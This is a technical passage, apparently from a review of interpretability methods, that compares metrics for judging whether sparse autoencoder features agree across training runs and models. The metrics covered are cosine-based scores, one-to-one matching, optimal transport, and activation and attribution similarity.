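*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) replicated the work of Sharkey and colleagues on a model with 128 neurons per MLP layer. When the replication team plotted each feature's best cosine instead of averaging them, most features fell into one of two groups. Robert Huben then studied this pattern further by comparing smaller dictionaries with larger ones, using six dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features trained on the 128-dimensional activations of one layer. When he measured the set of 1,024 features against the set of 8,192, the best cosines had one peak near 1 and another near 0.3.

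Huben suspected that the lower peak consisted of features with no relation to the larger dictionary. To test this, he generated dictionaries of random vectors of the same sizes and compared the distributions of best cosines below 0.5. The histograms for learned and random features looked almost the same. The distance he measured between the learned distribution and the random ones was usually somewhat larger than the distance between random ones, but less than twice as large.

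The chance baseline provides a check that doesn't depend on Huben's simulations. For 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions, the most likely value of the largest cosine is about 0.32, and 95% of values should lie between 0.29 and 0.39 (again a new calculation, not Huben's). In the replication, the lower peak lies at roughly 0.25 to 0.4. Chance alone can therefore explain the peak's position and most of its width, so we don't need to assume that the features are weakly similar.

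These features are not necessarily random. A meaningful feature that the larger dictionary missed would also have a best cosine of about 0.33, because its nearest neighbour would be an unrelated feature. Huben listed this as one of three possible explanations, along with dead features and features that fit noise, but his data could not distinguish between them. Dead features would fit the pattern particularly well, since a feature that dies early in training receives no further updates and stays near its random starting direction.

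The result does not carry over to every low score. In the GPT-2 comparison, one feature without a close match had its nearest neighbours at a cosine of about 0.3, close to Huben's lower peak. But GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and the chance baseline for 768 features in that space is about 0.11. A cosine of 0.3 therefore probably reflects some real relation between the features, or at least a shared tendency to point in the more heavily used directions. This is a single example, so it doesn't establish what the unmatched features in larger models usually are.

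The two peaks also mean that the average mainly reflects the proportion of features that are matched, not the number. Huben found that more than 90% of features in the 256-feature dictionary belonged to the upper group, compared with less than 25% in the 4,096-feature dictionary. Suppose the proportions were exactly 90% and 25%, and that matched features scored 1 and unmatched ones 0.3. MMCS would then be 0.93 for the small dictionary and 0.48 for the large one, even though the large one would have over four times as many matched features (about 1,024 versus 230).

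If every feature is either matched perfectly or not at all, the share $p$ that is matched follows from the score $m$ and the chance baseline $c$:

$$p = \frac{m - c}{1 - c}$$

Given a baseline of 0.14 for their largest dictionary, the mean of 0.4 that Sharkey and colleagues obtained would be consistent with about 30% of features having exact counterparts. It would be equally consistent with no feature having a match better than 0.4.

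For the same reason, progress during training can be hard to see in the average. In the replication, MMCS rose only slowly as training continued, but the number of features with a best cosine above 0.9 grew significantly. Reports of MMCS should therefore include the distribution, or at least the share of features above a threshold.

Several recent studies use the share of features whose best cosine passes a threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports both the mean and the fraction of features with a best cosine above 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) doesn't use the mean. It calls a feature stable if its best match reaches 0.7 in every other run and unstable if it does so in none, and it leaves the rest unlabelled. When the distribution has two well-separated peaks, the exact threshold between them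 hardly matters, because few features lie there. Otherwise, moving the threshold can change the result considerably, which is a good reason to report several. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports five, from 0.5 to 0.9.

The share of features above a threshold has some of the same weaknesses as the mean. It depends on the direction of comparison, several features in $A$ can match the same feature in $B$, and adding features to $B$ can raise it but never lower it. In the plane, with a threshold of 0.9, one of the three features in $A$ has a match in $B$, while two of the three in $B$ have a match in $A$.

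The score also depends on how signs are treated. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* takes the absolute value of each cosine, so two features that point in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. However, feature activations in a ReLU SAE are never negative, so one of these features can only add what the other subtracts. Taking the absolute value also doubles the number of directions that could match by chance, but this matters little in high dimensions. For 8,192 features in 128 dimensions, it raises the chance baseline only from 0.33 to 0.34.

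### What decoder directions leave out

MMCS between decoder vectors does not measure when features activate. Mammal features from two SAEs could have identical decoder vectors, and so a cosine similarity of 1, even if absorption stops one of them from activating on pigs. Comparing encoder vectors captures part of what determines activation, but omits the biases and, in a TopK SAE, the competition with other features.

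Features with similar decoder vectors are usually active on similar text. For the two GPT-2 SAEs, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares the decoder cosine of feature pairs with the similarity of their activations. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination was 0.87, or a correlation of about 0.93. A high decoder cosine is therefore good evidence of similar behaviour, at least for these SAEs. The figure excludes pairs with a lower cosine, so the same relationship may not hold for them.

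Dead features, which are never active, are a more practical problem because MMCS gives their decoder vectors the same weight as any others. If a fifth of the features in $A$ are dead and still point in random directions, and the chance baseline is 0.33, the score would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.87 even if every working feature had a perfect counterpart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* therefore treats a feature as alive only if the cosine between its own encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1. This filter requires no text, but it only indirectly indicates whether a feature is ever active.

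Like cosine similarity, MMCS requires both sets of features to be in the same activation space, so it generally cannot compare features from different models directly. Randomly rotating one model's activation space would reduce even a perfect score to about the chance baseline.

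## What changes when each feature can be matched only once?

In the three-direction example, $B$'s feature at 90 degrees is the best match for $A$'s features at both 60 and 120 degrees. If each feature can have only one partner, one of those two must be paired with something else. Researchers choose the pairing with the highest total similarity. Finding that pairing is called the assignment problem.

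### The assignment problem

The nine cosines between the two sets are:

| | B, 0° | B, 10° | B, 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0° | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.000 |
| A, 60° | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.866 |
| A, 120° | −0.500 | −0.342 | 0.866 |

A one-to-one matching uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so there are six possible matchings. The best one uses 1.000, 0.643 and 0.866, which average 0.836.

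Taking the largest available entry at each step doesn't reliably find this matching. After the first pick, 1.000, two entries tie at 0.866. Taking the one in the 60-degree row leaves the 120-degree feature with −0.342, and the average drops to 0.508.

The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best matching without trying every possibility. It relies on the fact that subtracting a constant from a whole column lowers the total of every matching equally, because every matching uses that column once. Suppose we subtract 0.223 from the last column. The largest entries in the three rows are now 1.000, 0.643 and 0.643, and in the middle row the columns for 10 and 90 degrees tie. The matching above now takes a largest entry from every row, so no other matching can have a higher total. The algorithm searches for adjustments that make such a choice possible. Its running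 time grows with the cube of the number of features, so doubling the size of both sets can make it take eight times as long.

The algorithm pairs every feature, even those with no good match. $A$'s feature at 60 degrees is paired with one 50 degrees away, although its nearest neighbour is only 30 degrees away. Being paired is therefore not evidence that two features are similar, and researchers still have to check the cosine.

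The matched score is 0.836 in both directions, while the MMCS is 0.911 from $A$ to $B$ and 0.950 from $B$ to $A$. For sets of equal size, the matched score can never exceed the MMCS in either direction, because a feature's partner is at best its nearest neighbour.

### PW-MCC

In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed the average similarity after matching as a practical measure of consistency. They took the formula from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals into their sources, where it is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

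$$\mathrm{MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert b_j \rVert}, \qquad n = \min(|A|, |B|)$$

Here $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings with $n$ pairs. The formula gives the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) when applied to two learned sets of the same size, and the ground-truth version (GT-MCC) when applied to a learned set and the true features of synthetic data. Despite their names, both average cosines, not Pearson correlations. With more than two runs, researchers average PW-MCC over all pairs of runs.

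The absolute value is used because the exact definition of agreement allows the scaling factor between two matched features to be negative. This makes sense in independent component analysis because flipping the sign of both a source and its weights leaves the mixture unchanged. For ReLU SAEs, taking the absolute value is slightly too lenient, as it is with MMCS.

When the sets differ in size, the formula leaves out the larger set's unmatched features. For example, adding a feature at 60 degrees to $B$ raises the matched score from 0.836 to 0.955, and $B$'s feature at 10 degrees no longer counts. One-to-one matching therefore prevents a large dictionary from inflating the score only if the two dictionaries are the same size.

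One-to-one matching still needs a chance baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score of random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of chance.

Matching also takes much more computation than finding nearest neighbours. Comparing two sets of 65,536 features involves 4.3 billion cosines. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2025 paper, reports that one PW-MCC calculation of this size took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

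### Shared features and thresholds

Paulo and Belrose count shared features instead of averaging, and they use a stricter rule. They compute one matching from the decoder vectors and another from the encoder vectors. A feature is shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in both. The encoder condition excludes pairs of features that add similar directions to the reconstruction but respond to different inputs.

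The encoder and decoder matchings tend to disagree where similarity is low. In two SAEs with 32,768 features each, pairs on which they agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the rest. Ghosh and colleagues, who use a similar rule, prove that the two matchings will eventually coincide if the encoder and decoder vectors converge to the same well-separated features as the training data grows. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one of these assumptions doesn't hold yet.

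One-to-one matching and nearest neighbours usually give the same answer. Paulo and Belrose found the same cosine under both methods for the vast majority of features. Where the nearest neighbour was closer than the assigned partner, it already had another partner. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest neighbours because they take much less computation. When they switched to one-to-one matching as a check, 97.8% of the features matched under either rule were matched under both.

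The methods agree closely on the SAEs that these researchers trained, but geometry alone does not guarantee this, and the agreement could fail for dictionaries with many near-duplicates. If two features each have a cosine of at least $\theta$ with the same third feature, their cosine with each other is at least $2\theta^2 - 1$. At a threshold of 0.9 that bound is 0.62, so only fairly similar features can share a match. At 0.7 it is −0.02, so even two perpendicular features could share one.

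The information used for matching may not matter much for comparing methods either. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched features from an image model once by decoder cosine and once by their average activation on each of 50,000 images. The methods ranked in the same order under both matchings on three consistency metrics.

The threshold matters more, because a cosine of 0.7 is too low to make two features interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula for how much the contributions of two features to the activations differ. Relative to the size of the first contribution, the squared difference is

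$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their lengths. If both features have exactly the same activations, then $r = \rho = 1$, and a decoder cosine of 0.7 still gives a difference of 0.6. To get the difference down to 0.25, the cosine must be at least 0.875.

Li also tested interchangeability directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a feature and, separately, its match from another seed's SAE, then compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 0.25 times the first change's squared size, a limit Li chose himself. Across three settings, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

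The cosines still predicted the outcome well once Li fitted the thresholds to a separate set of SAEs. A rule requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting on the first test images. These thresholds come from image models and may not carry over to language models, but they suggest that a decoder cosine of 0.7 is enough to identify related features, not interchangeable ones.

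### Tests with known features

Consistency can stand in for quality only if PW-MCC is high when SAEs recover the true features and low when they don't. Song and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. In their first test, they drew 16 random features in 8 dimensions and made each of 50,000 activation vectors by adding three of the features with random weights. They then trained 16-feature SAEs from five seeds. TopK SAEs with $k = 3$ reached a GT-MCC of 0.97. ReLU SAEs peaked at 0.72 and ended at 0.63. For both kinds, PW-MCC followed GT-MCC during training and finished close to it.

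The ReLU score of 0.63 is close to chance, because with so few dimensions, two unrelated sets of 16 directions would score roughly 0.6 after matching (a new calculation, like the other chance values below).

The comparison may also put ReLU SAEs at a disadvantage. The random weights come from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative. A ReLU SAE needs two opposite features to represent one true feature that can be either positive or negative, and with 16 features it doesn't have enough. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proofs keeps the $k$ values of largest magnitude along with their signs. If their experiment used the same encoder, the TopK SAE didn't have this problem, and the gap is weak evidence about SAEs whose activations are never negative.

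Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so Song and colleagues also tested TopK SAEs of the wrong size.

| True features | Learned features | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many learned features, SAEs recovered the true features well but agreed less with each other. This can happen when two runs duplicate different true features. Suppose there are two true features, at 0 and 90 degrees, and each SAE learns three features. The first run learns directions at 0, 0 and 90 degrees, and the second learns 0, 90 and 90. Both have a GT-MCC of 1, since only the two best matches count. PW-MCC has to pair all three features. Two pairs match perfectly, but the third pairs a spare copy at 0 degrees with one at 90, so the score is 0.67. MMCS would be 1 in both directions, because it allows copies to share a match.

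Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. In their experiment, the copies were not exact, but learned features well beyond the 80 best matches were still highly similar to the true features. A low PW-MCC can therefore mean that the SAEs are too large, even if both contain every true feature.

With too few learned features, both scores fell. Chance explains much of the GT-MCC of 0.75, so the score is weak evidence that the SAE recovered most of what it could. In a similar experiment with 20-dimensional activations, Song and colleagues measured a GT-MCC of 0.742 and a PW-MCC of 0.621. In that space, a random direction's best match among 800 others has an expected cosine of about 0.67. The chance level for PW-MCC, with only 80 candidates, is a little over 0.5. Both scores are only modestly above chance.

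In all of these tests, PW-MCC was close to or below GT-MCC, and Song and colleagues describe it as a practical lower bound on recovery. The formula doesn't guarantee this bound, because two SAEs can share the same errors.

Real text also contains some concepts far more often than others. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided the 800 true features into ten clusters of 80 and made the most common cluster ten times as frequent as the rarest. The SAE's 80 features were distributed across the clusters even more unevenly than the data. The number assigned to each cluster was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.34, which gives about 36 features for the most common cluster and one or two for the rarest. Recovery was better in the common clusters.

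A larger version had 400,000 true features in 50,000 clusters and an SAE with 1,000 features. Matched pairs that were active more often were more similar across runs. An average over all features can hide this pattern, so Song and colleagues recommend breaking down PW-MCC by activation frequency.

PW-MCC may also help in choosing $k$. Reconstruction always improves as $k$ rises, so it can't show when $k$ is too high. In the synthetic tests, both GT-MCC and PW-MCC fell when $k$ was too far above or below the true number of active features.

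### When must two runs agree?

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement from TopK SAEs, based on the spark condition. This condition requires that no two different combinations of at most $k$ features produce the same activation vector. The three directions of $A$ meet it for $k = 1$, since none is a multiple of another. They fail it for $k = 2$ because the unit vectors at 0 and 120 degrees add up to the unit vector at 60 degrees, so an SAE could describe the same activation with one feature or with the other two. In general, the condition holds if every group of $2k$ feature vectors is linearly independent. Exact duplicates violate it even for $k = 1$.

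The theorem is adapted from a 2015 result by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer. For a dictionary of $m$ features, it states that there is a set of

$$N = k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse combinations with the following property. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition, and both reproduce the resulting $N$ activation vectors exactly with at most $k$ active features each, the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their features. This is the exact agreement that PW-MCC approximates.

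Song and colleagues connect the theorem to SAEs through a round trip, in which the SAE decodes a list of at most $k$ feature activations into an activation vector and then encodes that vector again. If this returns the original list for every such list, the spark condition must hold. Otherwise two different lists would decode to the same vector, and the encoder, which gives only one output per vector, could not return both.

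The theorem does not cover even the small synthetic experiment, which used 50,000 samples. With 16 features and $k = 3$, there are 560 possible groups of three, so the theorem's set has 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples. That number is sufficient, not a minimum, and TopK SAEs evidently did well with much less data, but the theorem does not explain their success. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features, 32 of them active at a time, on 500 million tokens. For SAEs of that size, the formula gives a number of samples with 201 digits.

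The theorem's other assumptions are just as demanding. It requires perfect reconstruction, but Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE on Gemma left 15% of the variance unexplained. Song and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction ensures the round trip if every possible list of at most $k$ activations occurs in the training data. There are infinitely many such lists, so no finite dataset can contain them all.

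Song and colleagues originally argued that TopK SAEs are consistent because TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's prerequisites. In the more cautious 2026 version, they acknowledge that the data assumption cannot be verified from finite observations, and they treat a high PW-MCC on a language model as empirical evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee.

### Optimal transport

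One-to-one matching is a poor fit when one broad feature corresponds to several narrow ones, because only one of them can be its partner. Optimal transport relaxes the rule by letting a feature divide its weight among several partners. If each set has a total weight of 1, spread evenly over its features, the task is to find the amounts $T_{ij}$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A|}, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{|B|}, \quad T_{ij} \ge 0$$

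Optimal transport gives the same best score as one-to-one matching with signed cosines when the two sets are the same size, but the methods differ when the sizes differ. With the fourth feature added to $B$, the matched score was 0.955 because one-to-one matching left out one of $B$'s features. Optimal transport has to use all four, and its score is 0.864. For example, half the weight of $A$'s feature at 60 degrees goes to the identical feature in $B$ and half goes to the one at 10 degrees.

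Researchers also use transport to measure the distance between two individual features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) calculates a transport matrix over pairs of features, as above, and contrasts this with an earlier method that treats each feature as a distribution over the hidden states where it is active, measures the transport distance between these distributions, and picks the nearest feature. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) applies transport distances to SAEs from different layers of the same model. A language model judged substantially more of the pairs matched this way to be similar than of the pairs matched by competing methods. However, matching features across layers is a different problem from matching them across seeds, because the representation itself changes between layers.

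Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark, then under review, that compares cosine and optimal-transport matching of features learned from different random seeds. The benchmark evaluates the matches by removing features and substituting one for another, so it tests whether matched features have the same effect on the model as well as whether they look alike.

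## What do activation similarity and attribution similarity measure?

Cosine-based scores such as MMCS and PW-MCC work only within one activation space, so they can't compare features from different models. Bricken and colleagues proposed two kinds of comparison that work across models. One is based on the tokens that activate a feature, and the other on the feature's effects on the model's predictions.

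Bricken and colleagues applied both measures to their two one-layer transformers, A and B, which differ only in their seeds. They learned 4,096 features from each transformer, using the same SAE settings but activations from different tokens. A feature that appears in both sets was therefore learned despite differences in both the model and the training text. In set A, 168 features were active on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. They excluded both groups from their analysis, leaving 3,636 features.

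### Activation similarity

Activation similarity is the Pearson correlation between two features' activations over the same text:

$$s_{act}(i, j) = \mathrm{corr}_t\big(f_i^A(t),\; f_j^B(t)\big)$$

Here $f_i^A(t)$ and $f_j^B(t)$ are the activations of A's feature $i$ and B's feature $j$ at token $t$. For each feature in set A, Bricken and colleagues found the feature in set B with the highest activation similarity. The median of these best scores was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the neurons of the two transformers in the same way.

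A simplified case helps in judging the 0.72. Suppose each feature is active on few tokens, and always equally strongly. If feature $i$ is active on $n_i$ tokens, feature $j$ on $n_j$, and both on $n_{ij}$, then

$$s_{act}(i, j) \approx \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\, n_j}}$$

Two features that are active equally often must share 72% of their tokens to score 0.72. But a feature active on 1,000 tokens scores almost the same, 0.71, against one active on 500 of those tokens and no others. A score near the median could therefore come from two noisy versions of one feature, or from a broad feature in one set that is split into narrower ones in the other. Bricken and colleagues suggest splitting as one explanation for low scores, the other being that the two transformers learned different features.

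Bricken and colleagues also used a variant that makes splitting easier to spot, and with it they traced how features split as dictionaries of the same transformer grew. The variant takes the cosine between two features' activations over only the tokens where the first feature is active, does the same for the second feature, and keeps the higher result. In the example, both features have constant activations on the 500 tokens where the narrow one is active, so the score is 1. The variant would also work between models because it uses only activations.

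Real activations vary in strength, and the strongest ones dominate the correlation. An activation of 8 adds 64 times as much to the sum of squares as an activation of 1. Two features can therefore have a high activation similarity even when their weak activations differ. The Arabic-script feature in set A has a counterpart in set B with an activation similarity of 0.91, although B's feature is more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1.

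Bricken and colleagues studied three other features in similar detail. Those for DNA sequences and Hebrew script both had a best match of 0.92, and one for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) had a best match of 0.85. These three and the Arabic feature are all above the median, but the team had picked them because they were easy to analyse. The typical feature correlates with its best match about as strongly as A's Arabic feature correlates with a simple score for Arabic characters (0.74).

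### Logit weight similarity

Two features can have high activation similarity even if their models use them differently or don't use them at all. SAEs find single-word features even in networks with random weights, as Bricken and colleagues also saw when they shuffled transformer A's weights. SAEs trained on two such networks could both find a feature for the word "span", and the activation similarity would be close to 1 because the word occurs in the same places in both networks' input.

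A feature's effects on the output can fill this gap. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP layer's output leads almost directly to the logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Each feature therefore has an approximately fixed effect on every logit, in proportion to its activation. Bricken and colleagues calculated these effects, called logit weights, as

$$v_i = d_i\, W_{down}\, \pi L\, W_{unembed}$$

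where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector and $W_{down}$ holds the MLP layer's output weights. The product $\pi L$ approximates the normalisation step by removing the mean and applying a fixed scale, and $W_{unembed}$ converts the result into logits. The list $v_i$ has one entry per vocabulary token. Logit weight similarity is the correlation between two such lists:

$$s_{logit}(i, j) = \mathrm{corr}_k\big(v_{ik}^A,\; v_{jk}^B\big)$$

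where $k$ runs over the vocabulary. The calculation requires no text, but the two models must have the same vocabulary.

The two measures often give different results. The Arabic pair has an activation similarity of 0.91 but a logit weight similarity of only 0.23. The most extreme case is a pair of features that respond mainly to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activation similarity is 0.98, but the correlation between their logit weights is negative.

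### Interference in the logit weights

Bricken and colleagues found that both Arabic features strongly raise the logits of tokens used to write Arabic. The disagreement comes from the rest of the vocabulary, where each feature has many small weights that bear little relation to the other's. They attribute these small weights to interference from superposition, without which a model might ideally set them all to zero.

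A rough calculation shows how much these small weights can matter. Suppose that in both models every token's weight includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that a share $p$ of the vocabulary also has a common weight $w$. The expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,w^2}{p(1-p)\,w^2 + 1}$$

If 0.5% of tokens matter and their common weight is 7.7, the correlation is 0.23, the same as for the Arabic pair. These inputs are hypothetical. The two features would agree on every important token, and each of those tokens would stand far above the noise, but the correlation would still be low because the other 99.5% of entries contain only noise.

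For the PLOS ONE pair, the full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single shared weight of 10 gives an expected correlation of 0.002. Noise gives the measured correlation a standard deviation of about 0.0045, so it would be negative about a third of the time. A strongly negative correlation would need another explanation, such as noise that isn't independent between the models.

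The small weights may also have little influence on predictions. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature's effect on a token may not matter if other parts of the network have already made that token implausible. For example, lowering the logit of "elephant" after "@pone" barely changes the model's predictions, since the probability of "elephant" was already close to zero.

### The attribution vector

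The most direct remedy would be to remove each feature at every token and measure how much the prediction worsens. If removing either of two features worsens predictions of the same tokens, the two must have been predicting the same thing. Bricken and colleagues thought this would take too much computation, so they devised an approximation that takes less.

At each token $t$, take the feature's activation $f_i(t)$. Then look up the token that actually comes next in the text, $y_{t+1}$, and find the feature's logit weight for it. The product is the attribution score:

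$$a_i(t) = f_i(t)\; v_{i,\,y_{t+1}}$$

The scores for a large random sample of tokens form the attribution vector, and attribution similarity is the correlation between two of these vectors:

$$s_{attr}(i, j) = \mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_i^A(t),\; a_j^B(t)\big)$$

Suppose two features are active at the same two of four positions, with the same activations, but have different weights for the tokens that follow.

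| Position | Activation of both features | Next-token weight, first feature | Next-token weight, second feature | Attribution, first feature | Attribution, second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | any | any | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | any | any | 0 | 0 |

The activation similarity is 1. The attribution vectors are (6, 2, 0, 0) and (−3, 4, 0, 0), with averages of 2 and 0.25. The products of their deviations from these averages add up to −12, and the squared deviations add up to 24 and 24.75, so the attribution similarity is −12/√(24 × 24.75) ≈ −0.49. At the first position, where both features are most active, the first feature raises the logit of the correct token while the second lowers it.

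Attribution solves the problem of the PLOS ONE pair because it uses only the weights of tokens that follow. When the next token is always a full stop, each feature's attribution vector is its activation vector times a constant, the feature's weight for the full stop. A positive constant does not change the correlation, so the pair's attribution similarity should be close to its activation similarity of 0.98.

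Bricken and colleagues found that attribution similarity "correlates quite highly" with activation similarity, but gave no coefficient. They concluded that features active on the same tokens in both transformers were useful for predicting the same tokens. Activation similarity was therefore a good enough proxy for both kinds of agreement, at least in their one-layer models.

### How independent is the second measure?

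Some of this agreement follows from the formula, because both similarities use the same activations and a feature's attribution is zero wherever its activation is zero. If the second feature in the table had weights of 1 and 2 instead of −1 and 2, the two features would still favour opposite positions, but their attribution similarity would be 0.69. Two features that are active together and generally raise the logit of the correct token will tend to have similar attributions, even if they differ in which tokens they promote most. The result supports Bricken and colleagues' claim that matched features help with the same predictions, but it is weaker evidence that their effects match in detail.

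Attribution also depends on where zero is set on the scale of logit weights. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a feature's logit weights have no natural zero. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero. In the table, adding 3 to all of the second feature's weights would change the attribution vector from (−3, 4, 0, 0) to (6, 10, 0, 0) and the attribution similarity from −0.49 to 0.58.

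A more exact formula avoids the problem. For a small change, the effect of a feature on the log probability of the next token is

$$f_i(t)\Big(v_{i,\,y_{t+1}} - \sum_k p_k(t)\, v_{ik}\Big)$$

where $p_k(t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $k$. The second term is the feature's average effect on the tokens the model considers likely. Adding a constant to all the weights raises both terms equally, so it cancels out. Bricken and colleagues' formula omits this term, along with changes in the normalisation. Suppose a model considers only "cat" and "dog" possible, and a feature adds 2 to both logits. Their formula would give a positive attribution whichever word came next, although the feature doesn't affect the prediction.

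### Text, rare features and the search for a best match

Comparing rare features requires a large text sample. A feature that is active on one token in a million will be active about 41 times in 41 million tokens, but probably never in 100,000. The PLOS ONE feature, which is active on 0.02% of tokens, will be active about 8,200 times in the larger sample and about 20 times in the smaller one.

Small samples can also produce false matches. If a feature is equally active on two tokens in the sample and inactive on the rest, a candidate active only on one of those two scores about 0.71. With thousands of candidates, such a coincidence is fairly likely. Studies should therefore report how often the features they compare were active and exclude those with too few examples.

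Random variation is a much smaller problem in a large sample. The best correlation among 4,096 unrelated, normally distributed candidates would average about 0.11 with 1,000 independent tokens and about 0.0006 with 41 million. Sparse activations in real text don't meet these assumptions, but sampling noise alone can't plausibly explain a median correlation of 0.72.

As with MMCS, a larger set can score higher because it contains more candidates. Each feature in set A had up to 4,096 candidates in set B, while each neuron had only 512. Some of the gap between 0.72 and 0.46 may come from this difference in set size. Comparing each neuron with the features of a 512-feature set would remove that difference. Running the feature comparison on two networks with random weights would show how much similarity comes from the text alone.

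The computation is manageable for sets of this size. Two sets of 4,096 features form 16.8 million pairs, and a program can keep a running total for each pair instead of storing every activation. If only 32 features from each set are active at a token, only 1,024 pairs need a new product added to their totals. For very large sets, storage for the totals becomes the limit, since two sets of 16 million features form 256 trillion pairs.

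### Why deeper models are harder

In a one-layer transformer, only the normalisation and a fixed matrix separate the MLP layer's output from the logits. Deeper models have more attention and MLP layers in between, so a feature may affect the logits differently in different contexts. A single list of logit weights may then be a poor description of what the feature does.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B. They reconstructed the activation after layer 12 with an SAE, removed one feature from the reconstruction, and ran the rest of the model on both versions. The difference between the two sets of logits is the feature's effect in that context. They repeated this in up to 64 contexts to see whether the effects point in a consistent direction.

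Hoang and colleagues studied three SAEs, using features that a standard procedure had selected for their influence on which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 features active in at least eight contexts, only 25 had effects along one consistent direction. About a fifth had effects with some simple structure, usually involving several dimensions, and the rest had effects that were diffuse or fit none of the patterns tested. Among 239 features associated with tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, three had a consistent direction. A low count makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another must raise different logits each time. All these features were chosen for particular tasks in one layer of one model, so they may not be typical.

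Variable effects rule out comparing a fixed list of logit weights, but they don't rule out comparing effects token by token. Copying features from two models might both raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. Attribution can capture this if it uses the model's gradient at each token instead of fixed weights:

$$a_i(t) = f_i(t)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y_{t+1})}{\partial f_i(t)}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the log probability of the next token changes with the feature's activation. A single backward pass through the later layers gives the gradient of this log probability with respect to the activation vector, and the dot product of that gradient with a feature's decoder vector is the derivative for that feature. This method, often called attribution patching, therefore takes much less compute than removing features one by one.

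The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but removing a feature may be a large change. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared attribution patching with 303 actual removals of single features in layer 12 of Pythia-410M. The size of the attribution had a correlation of 0.987 with the size of the measured effect on the chosen output. Attribution had a much weaker correlation, 0.506, with the share of the total change in probabilities that involved the selected token. The strength of the feature's activation had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the overall change in the model's predictions. This gives some support to using activations in a deeper model as a proxy for how much a feature matters, but not for which tokens it makes more likely.

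A feature can also look important by one measure and unimportant by the other. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that in experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma models, about a third of the selected cases had non-negligible attribution even though an activation-based score implied little or no change.

In deeper models, a feature can also affect predictions at later tokens, because later attention layers can carry its influence forward. In Bricken and colleagues' transformers, attention comes before the MLP layer, so a feature affects only the prediction at its own position. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) measures the effect of removing a feature from Gemma-2-2B at the token where the feature is active, and one and three tokens later. The attribution formula above would miss the later effects unless it included the log probabilities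 of later tokens.

Another weakness of removing features is that other parts of the network may do the same job. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied GPT-2 on prompts where the model must choose between two names. Removing 15 features that responded to particular names reduced the average logit difference between the two names from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. Each feature contributed to the answer, but the network didn't depend on them. When individual effects are this small, noise makes up much of what the experiment measures, so two features that do the same job could have poorly correlated effects.

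### Comparing the effects of matched features

Researchers have rarely used removal to compare features from different runs. Li notes that earlier comparisons of SAEs trained with different seeds relied on directions or activations. His removal experiments on image models are the closest test of Bricken and colleagues' conclusion in deeper networks. He used 12-block models and examined 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings.

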